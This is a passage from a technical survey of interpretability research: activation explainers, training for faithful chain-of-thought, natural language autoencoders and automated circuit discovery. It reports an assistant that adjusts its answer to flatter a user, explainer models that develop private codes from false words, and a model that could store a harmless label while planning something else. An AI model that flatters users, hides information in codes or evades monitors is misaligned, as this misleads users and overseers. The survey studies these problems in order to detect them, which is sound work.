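| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3 | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned map | 21.5 | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | not reported | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
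| Qwen3-8B, random map | 0.1 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest training feature | none | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The last row is a lookup that returns the description of the most similar feature in the training set. On full activations, the lookup beats every assistant that needs a map, which suggests the maps work for the features they were trained on but transfer badly to other vectors. Aligning the map in advance raises the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, without giving the model more information about how the target works. On held-out features, the aligned 70B model matches the copy on simulator score.

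The strongest evidence against self-knowledge is in the second row. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture as the target and very similar training, describes the target's features as well as the copy does. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1 with the judge, higher than the copy's 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between activations predicts how well one model can explain another, but they still describe the result as privileged access. For features, at least, it would be more accurate to describe it as access shared by related models.

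The aligned 70B model is still 16 points behind the copy on full activations. A single linear map per layer can't perfectly match two networks of different depth and width, so the remaining gap might come from this mismatch or from a real advantage of the copy.

Shared coordinates can't explain the hint results, which involve no vector, and they explain little of the patching results. When Li and colleagues retrained the patching assistants without the pasted vector, Qwen's exact match on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama scored on Qwen with the vector. With Llama as the target, Llama without the vector also scored higher than Qwen with it (45.2 against 41.7). The copy seems to benefit mainly from having access to the target's unpatched answer to the text, which it can get by self-simulation and has to report whenever the paste changes nothing.

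An experiment could separate self-knowledge from shared coordinates by building a twin of the target that computes the same function in a different grid. For a rotation matrix $R$, one replaces every residual-stream vector $h$ with $Rh$ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}} R^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\, W_{\text{write}}$$

Here $W_{\text{read}}$ are the matrices that read from the residual stream and $W_{\text{write}}$ are those that write to it. In models like Llama, this transformation leaves every output unchanged once the learned gains in the rescaling steps are merged into the neighbouring weights. The twin performs all of the target's computations but in different coordinates, so it can no more use the target's vectors directly than Qwen can. Researchers would give the twin and Qwen the same kind of randomly initialised map and the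 same training data. If the twin did much better than Qwen, running the same computation would be an advantage in itself, but if it did no better, the copy's advantage would come from sharing the target's coordinates.

It would also help to run the opposite comparison, in which researchers fine-tune a copy of the target to behave differently on some questions while keeping its activations closely aligned with the target's. They could then train the copy to explain the original target and test it on the questions where the two behave differently. If the copy relies on simulating itself, its mistakes should lean towards its own behaviour. Li and colleagues' comparison with Llama-3-8B comes close to this for features, but they don't report it for patching or hints.

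Anyone who only wants good descriptions can ignore the distinction and train a copy of the target or a closely related model. But the distinction matters a lot for the argument from competence, because neither a shared grid nor the ability to produce the target's answers is knowledge of how the target produces them.

### Rewarding explanations that help a second model predict

All of these methods train a model to answer questions about a target. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead train an ordinary assistant so that the reasoning it writes before an answer tells the reader more about its behaviour. They reward the reasoning if it lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the assistant would answer to an altered prompt:

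$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\,\big]$$

The simulator $g$ reads the original prompt $x_o$, the assistant's reasoning $r_o$, its answer $y_o$ and the altered prompt $x_c$. The score is 1 if $g$ correctly predicts the assistant's answer $y_c$ to the altered prompt.

In most of the experiments, the original prompt contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the altered prompt omits the cue. Like the faithfulness reward described earlier, this reward penalises both leaving out a real influence and inventing one. It doesn't discourage the assistant from following the cue.

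To see whether the reasoning adds anything, Hase and Potts have the simulator make another prediction from the answer alone. They give extra weight to examples where the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse. When the assistant's reasoning fails the test, the assistant rewrites it to state the influence of the cue openly, with up to ten attempts to pass. Training then makes the successful version $r^+$ more likely and the failed one $r^-$ less likely:

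$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $R$ is the weight of the example and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With the same reward, this method reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187.

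The score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that mattered and how often it dismisses one that didn't. Reasoning that never mentions cues would score zero. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four data sets. On one set of logic problems, the simulator detected 87% of the influential cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test to a model in its prompt helped, but much less than training.

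In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the assistant noted her opinion in passing, called the act minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. Without her opinion in the prompt, it answers yes. She still gets a flattering answer, but she can now see that the assistant adjusted it to match her opinion.

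The new reasoning may not describe the old process, because training may have changed how the assistant reaches its answer as well as how it describes doing so. It used to argue for "no", and now it argues for "yes" and then gives in. To keep its behaviour stable, Hase and Potts include its earlier answers to altered prompts in the training data, and predictions from the answer alone hardly change. But the model being explained is also the one being trained to explain, so they lack the fixed reference that Li and colleagues get by freezing the target model.

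Training helps only a little on questions without a planted cue. Hase and Potts had a model write related questions, for example by replacing a mineral mixture with a gas mixture, and kept those where the simulator and the assistant disagreed about the right answer. Training improved the simulator's predictions by about two points. On two of the four data sets, the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning, and on a general-knowledge test the predictions did not improve.

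The training also failed to carry over to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. On these cues, the score of the largest model Hase and Potts trained, Qwen3-235B, rose only from 53% to 57%, while on cues in favour of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. Training on either cues or the model-written questions did not help with the other, so they had to train separate models for the two.

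## Rewarding an explanation for reconstructing the activation

Training an assistant on recorded answers limits researchers to properties they already know how to label. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no labels because it uses the reconstruction check as a reward. One model describes an activation in English, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic used it in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

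### Two models with a text between them

The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target. Like an activation oracle, it receives the activation at a placeholder token. It then writes an explanation made up of four or five short snippets of text. The second model, the reconstructor, consists of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so only their direction matters.

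With $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor, $h$ for an activation and $z$ for an explanation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

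At each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation in a batch. The reconstructor learns from them by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning.

This fails if both models start as copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and so writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one by listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on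 16 GPUs.

Nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be readable. If the verbalizer wrote "zq" for every text about Korea and the reconstructor learned what it stood for, the error would fall just as much. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \parallel V_{\text{init}})$, which grows as the verbalizer's word choice drifts from that of its warm-started version. This keeps the explanations fluent, although their writing quality still declines during training. The penalty does little for accuracy, because an explanation can be just as fluent with a wrong name as with the right one.

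Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method and, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026), trained a version on Qwen3-8B, with a warm start on LatentQA questions and predicting nearby tokens. As a sanity check, Chalnev rebuilt an activation from each description and looked for the nearest match among 1,000 originals, which was correct 95.7% of the time. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is general, because reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly.

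The descriptions also leave a lot out. When Qwen was about to answer a sum with a two-digit result, a linear probe on the activation found the first digit every time. Chalnev's descriptions included that digit about half the time and never gave the whole answer.

### What the explanations gain from training

Since the reward measures only reconstruction, the explanations might get better at reconstruction without telling a reader anything more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on three Claude models with five tasks, in which a grader uses the explanations to recover something the researchers already know about the input or the target's behaviour. Performance on all five tasks improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the input text would probably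 do well on every task. The results therefore compare stages of training but don't establish that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and used a stricter test. In their example, the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", and a judge model has to work out from an explanation who lent the book. They compare the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer given the explanation of this text with the probability it assigns given the explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book". If the explanations mention only a loan, the two probabilities will be the same. After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong one did. A few hundred training steps raised this ratio to between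 three and eleven, so the explanations came to carry more information about the particular text.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of an explanation has anything to do with what the target does next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the target's activation at that point:

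$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{mouse}}) - R(z_{\text{rabbit}}), \qquad h \;\to\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

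This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn an edited sentence into a direction that matters to the target. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate, since adding a "mouse" direction might make the target mention mice regardless of what it had been planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem and offer a second experiment, in which the user asks for an odd number but even numbers earn a reward, according to the system prompt. Opus usually gives an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, which is hard to explain as a general push towards the edited words. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

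### Which claims are false

The explanation that mentions the rabbit also mentions a header, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the prompt. Confabulations like this are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 extract and judge every checkable claim about the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the claims about themes were right, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

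These figures cover only claims about the input, because researchers can't check a claim like "the model is planning a rhyme" against the text. A high error rate on the checkable claims is a reason to be cautious about the others.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and they found that recurring claims were more often true. This probably works because neighbouring activations share most of their information about the context, while the verbalizer fills in missing details separately for each one. If ten activations in a row all encode Korean history, all ten explanations are likely to mention it, but one may name King Jungjong and the next King Sejong. The rule can fail if one wrong guess is much more obvious than the others, because the verbalizer may repeat it.

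Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, while others have found that it rises. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of a Qwen2.5-7B NLA's claims that were plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues found more unsupported claims as reconstruction improved in all three of their models. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that at least 76% of each one's claims were unsupported by the source text. Their standard is strict, however. A correct report that the target plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported, because the text so far doesn't mention a rabbit.

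### Why the reward tolerates false details

Suppose that changing one detail turns an explanation $z$ into $z'$ and moves the rebuilt activation by $\delta = R(z') - R(z)$. The squared error then changes by

$$\lVert h - R(z') \rVert^2 - \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\,\delta \cdot \big(h - R(z)\big)$$

If the detail doesn't move the rebuilt activation, then $\delta$ is zero and the reward stays the same, whether or not the detail is true. If it moves the activation only a little, the reward changes only a little.

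Suppose, for illustration, that an activation has a squared length of 1, of which 0.60 represents the subject of the text (Korean history), 0.30 its genre, 0.01 the king it mentions, and 0.09 things that no explanation conveys, all in perpendicular directions. Leaving out the king adds 0.01 to the squared error. Naming the wrong king adds 0.02, because the rebuilt activation then lacks the right component and has a wrong one of the same size.

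| Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Right subject, genre and king | 0.09 |
| Right subject and genre, no king | 0.10 |
| Right subject and genre, wrong king | 0.11 |
| Wrong subject, right genre and king | 1.29 |

A wrong subject costs 60 times as much as a wrong king. Leaving the king out still beats naming the wrong one, so it may seem that the verbalizer should learn to stay silent when it is unsure. But the reconstructor is learning too, and it can learn to discount names. If the verbalizer names the right king with probability $p$ and the reconstructor scales the name's contribution by a factor $s$, the average error from the name is

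$$0.01\,(1 - 2ps + s^2)$$

This is smallest at $s = p$, where it equals $0.01\,(1 - p^2)$. For a guess that is right a quarter of the time, that is about 0.0094, compared with 0.01 for omitting the name. Once the reconstructor has adjusted, the verbalizer therefore gets slightly more reward for guessing a name than for omitting it, even though most of its guesses are false. The advantage is larger if the wrong kings resemble the right one in activation space.

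Two experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* fit this account. One added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. In the other, Claude wrote false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. So training removed useless text but kept false text that the reconstructor could use. The false summaries may have worked partly because they still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

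### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. A language model changes one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and leaves the rest alone. The claim counts as *grounded* if this lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(R(z), h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

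where $c_0$ is the average cosine similarity between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match.

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded, or 4% at the loosest threshold. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The score therefore seems to depend much more on the explanation's general meaning than on any one fact in it. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. A related control succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic known to be in the activation.

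*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), an unreviewed blog post, seems to contradict this. It replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once, which lowered the FVE of Anthropic's public NLAs by 0.394. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the names lowered it by only 0.103. Both results can be correct, because many changes that are negligible one at a time may add up. Some replacements also changed the subject. For example, swapping "Bing Maps" for "Stripe Payment" turns a text about maps into one about payments. Still, the post judged about 90% of such specifics to be false in its own NLA, so the reconstructor apparently gets useful information from false names, as one would expect if the names are informed guesses.

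False words can also become a code. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories generated from a template, so the correct description of each was known exactly. In one story, Mia carries a compass in a forest. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market carrying a mirror, but the explanation still scored 0.94. Changing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations mostly ignored the coded words, which shows that the codes were private to the original pair of models.

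Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. These tests are good at detecting a code that depends on exact wording, but they would probably miss the one in Dingeto's stories. If "market" stands for "forest", the French word for "market" can too. Dingeto demonstrated such codes only in very small models trained on artificial text, so whether large NLAs develop them is an open question.

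### Better rewards for the verbalizer

One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a term for the share of names and numbers in the explanation that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% while the FVE hardly changed, so the false names were evidently not essential to reconstruction. But the term also rewards the verbalizer for repeating the input, which an auditor can already read. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text would bias explanations away from information that can be extracted from activations alone.

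Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, accept that much of what can be recovered from an activation is the source text. Their system reconstructs that text, and a separate frozen model answers questions about the reconstruction, which a person can also inspect. The system recovered details up to 9.3 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. It is less clear how this would help with information that the target model computed and that isn't stated in the text.

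Lek and colleagues change what the reconstructor has to do. They show that the usual reward can ignore true information as well as tolerate false information. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that would receive the explanation $z$, the lowest error that any single guess $u$ of length 1 can reach is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

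If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, an explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the average of east and west is zero, so the error is no lower than before. In Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between north and east, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose east, and the explanation earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation. The researchers acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported claims, since it also scores explanations by how well they predict the activation.

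### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the verbalizer had mainly learned to split and merge its sentences differently, and the claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. Dingeto concluded that researchers should train the target instead. The resulting method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one of the target's layers and trains them together with the target:

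$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the target's weights, $\phi$ are the classifiers' weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary text-prediction loss, and $y$ is the content the researchers want to keep readable, such as which of 64 chosen words occurred recently. Because the second term also trains $\theta$, the target learns to store this content in a form that a linear classifier can read.

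In the template stories, new verbalizers trained on RECAP targets described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more modest. The first and last rows below give the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Pythia-160M, 64 chosen words | Ordinary target | RECAP target |
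|---|---|---|
| A new probe detects whether a word occurred | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the words the verbalizer states that are correct | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Share of the words present that the verbalizer states | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| A new probe tells the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still wrong, so the probe is more reliable. Dingeto would use the probe to check the verbalizer's claims.

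*Decodable but Not Faithful* reports a similar gap in the explanations that models write for their own answers. Training made an automatic checker's output easy to decode from the model's internal representation of its explanation. In one test on code, however, the model wrote fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms.

Training the target gives researchers something definite to check, but it loses much of what made NLAs attractive. Researchers have to choose the content in advance and have correct labels for it, whereas an NLA's explanation can mention something nobody thought to look for. Words outside the chosen list became no easier to monitor. RECAP also can't explain a model already trained without it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

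The target may also learn to look readable without becoming easier to understand. The extra loss rewards it for keeping a legible copy of the chosen content at one layer, but not for using it. When Dingeto patched the layer, the target's behaviour barely changed, and the paper concedes that a model could do its computation outside the part that researchers monitor. For words in a text, the labels at least ensure that the copy is accurate, but researchers have no such labels for a model's intentions. If they took labels from its visible behaviour, a model that behaved well during training while planning something else would learn to store the harmless label.

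## Locating and explaining a mechanism

A model's answer depends on many components acting one after another, so describing an activation is only part of explaining it. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI). Kevin Wang, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published its circuit of 26 heads in 2022, and it has become the field's standard test case.

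Finding a mechanism can mean locating the components that matter for a behaviour, explaining what each one does, or changing the behaviour by acting on them. Researchers check a location by disabling everything outside the proposed circuit and seeing whether the behaviour survives. They check an explanation against a known or published account, and a change by measuring its effects. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. A researcher can know that an attention head is indispensable without knowing what it does, or describe a name mover head correctly and then find that removing it hardly affects the behaviour.

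### Searching for the circuit

To search for a circuit automatically, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. To test a proposed circuit $C$, researchers give every edge outside it the value it would have on a different prompt, and compute the *faithfulness*

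$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the other prompt's answer, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. If the preference is 4 in the full model, −4 with every edge replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875.

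The ACDC algorithm (Conmy et al., 2023) ablates one edge at a time and drops every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It finds small circuits but takes a lot of computation. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran it on ten behaviours of GPT-2 Small, and each took about 3,400 to 20,000 runs of the model. On one behaviour, naming a country's capital, no threshold that Khadka tried gave a faithfulness of 0.9. Later methods estimate the effects of all edges together from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. These methods need only a few runs, but their estimates can be poor.

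The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such methods on four tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they give each its own measure. Both combine the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

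CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, while CMD penalises any departure from the full model. The difference matters because some attention heads reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. One gradient method scored a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which means its circuits favoured the correct name far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits would explain Gemma-2 poorly, so CMD is the better measure when the goal is to explain the model.

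The same gradient method, which averages its estimates over several steps between the two prompts, performed best overall. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Many methods now score between 0.01 and 0.03 on this task, so the task is no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for locating circuits. One team got the best CPR on GPT-2, 2.43, by averaging the scores of four existing methods. Another team dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This did well on IOI, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B it had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the standard gradient method's 0.14. A third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network,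 had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### Faithful circuits that miss the mechanism

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for IOI, so that they could check each method's edges against the true ones. Ablating each edge exactly gave the best CMD on GPT-2 (0.02), but on the small model it did worse than chance, ranking a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time. A crude gradient method with a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 did so 78% of the time. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models differ and they ran the exact method on fewer examples, since it is slow. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that the most faithful circuit is always the most accurate.

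A single faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a standard circuit search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit found for addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, so the tasks use different mechanisms. Yet the search returned one circuit for the mixture, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

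A dataset for one task may hide a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant works on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, one transferred in 86, and neither transferred in 7. If only one circuit transfers, it may contain the mechanisms for both variants, so the 7 pairs where neither transferred are the strongest evidence of distinct mechanisms. Rewarding an assistant for faithfulness would not encourage it to report two mechanisms when one circuit covers both.

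### An agent against six published accounts

Once researchers have found a circuit, they need to explain what its parts do. The first automated systems for this work had simpler targets. FIND (2023) tested how well a system could describe black-box functions. MAIA (2024) was an agent that designed its own experiments on individual neurons and features and revised its hypotheses based on the results.

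Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it whole published circuits to explain. For each circuit, the agent receives the components and 20 example prompts, and studies the components one at a time. In each round it reviews the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and chooses the next experiments. It can look at where a head attends, patch activations, and read off which words an intermediate activation favours. For one head in the IOI circuit, it tried a prompt in which both people do something ("Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to") and another about a company and a client. Afterwards, Claude groups the components by function, and a judge model, GPT-5, matches each explanation to one of the published ones.

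Over three runs on all six circuits, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its explanations came fairly close to the published accounts, but it had no consistent advantage over a much simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single prompt.

Haklay and colleagues think the comparison undervalues the agent because it scores only the final answer and gives no credit for testing hypotheses on new examples, which the single prompt can't do. Their criticism of the score is fair, but the extra experiments may also have added little, at least for circuits whose published descriptions are easy to guess. Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one for the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, without any experiments.

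Claude didn't have to guess the IOI circuit, the one circuit it could recite from memory. This recall was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original terms, and its answers contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit.

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

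$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

For both systems, the sharp fall in accuracy came only when $\alpha$ was above 0.7. Accuracy fell very little between 0.5 and 0.7. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or made out the original pattern through the noise, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The published accounts are also an imperfect standard. The "previous-token" head attends most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, and both systems found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that don't consistently behave as described in the original paper.

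### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose the swap test described earlier, which needs no published account. The researchers swap the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that decide what it writes to the residual stream (OV). They define the distance between two heads as

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

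where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The standard silhouette score measures this for each head as

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

with $a$ for the average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ for the average distance to the nearest other group. For example, a head at distance 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the next one scores 0.6.

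On average, neither system did well. The agent's groupings scored between −0.13 and 0.07 on the five circuits tested, and the single prompt's scored between −0.09 and 0.02. Both did better than random grouping but mostly worse than the published groupings. Individual runs varied a lot. On a circuit for completing acronyms, each system's best run scored 0.30, almost twice the published grouping's 0.16. That could be a real improvement or chance, since the circuit has only eight heads. The score agreed well with the published groupings on IOI in GPT-2 (a rank correlation of 0.74) but hardly at all on IOI in Pythia-160M (0.03).

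The swap score could help researchers choose among several runs, as Haklay and colleagues suggest. It would make a poor training reward for explanations because an ordinary clustering algorithm could do well on it using only the distances, without describing what any head does.

### Agents on circuits they can't have memorised

The obvious way to avoid memorised circuits is to use ones that nobody has written about. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights, so the program determines what every component does. But the resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench retrains such models until their weights look more natural, while penalising any contribution from components outside the intended circuit.

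In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a test of explanation from 84 of these models. They labelled each of the 163 components with one of five general roles and a short description. One model, for instance, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its MLP block detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

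The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit's location and a few of the model's inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a function for it, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. Two judge models score the descriptions and the agent's account of the whole task, and the lower of the two scores counts. The researchers also ran HyVE, with human judges, on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. The table compares the models used to run the agent.

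| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without error | Correct descriptions in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
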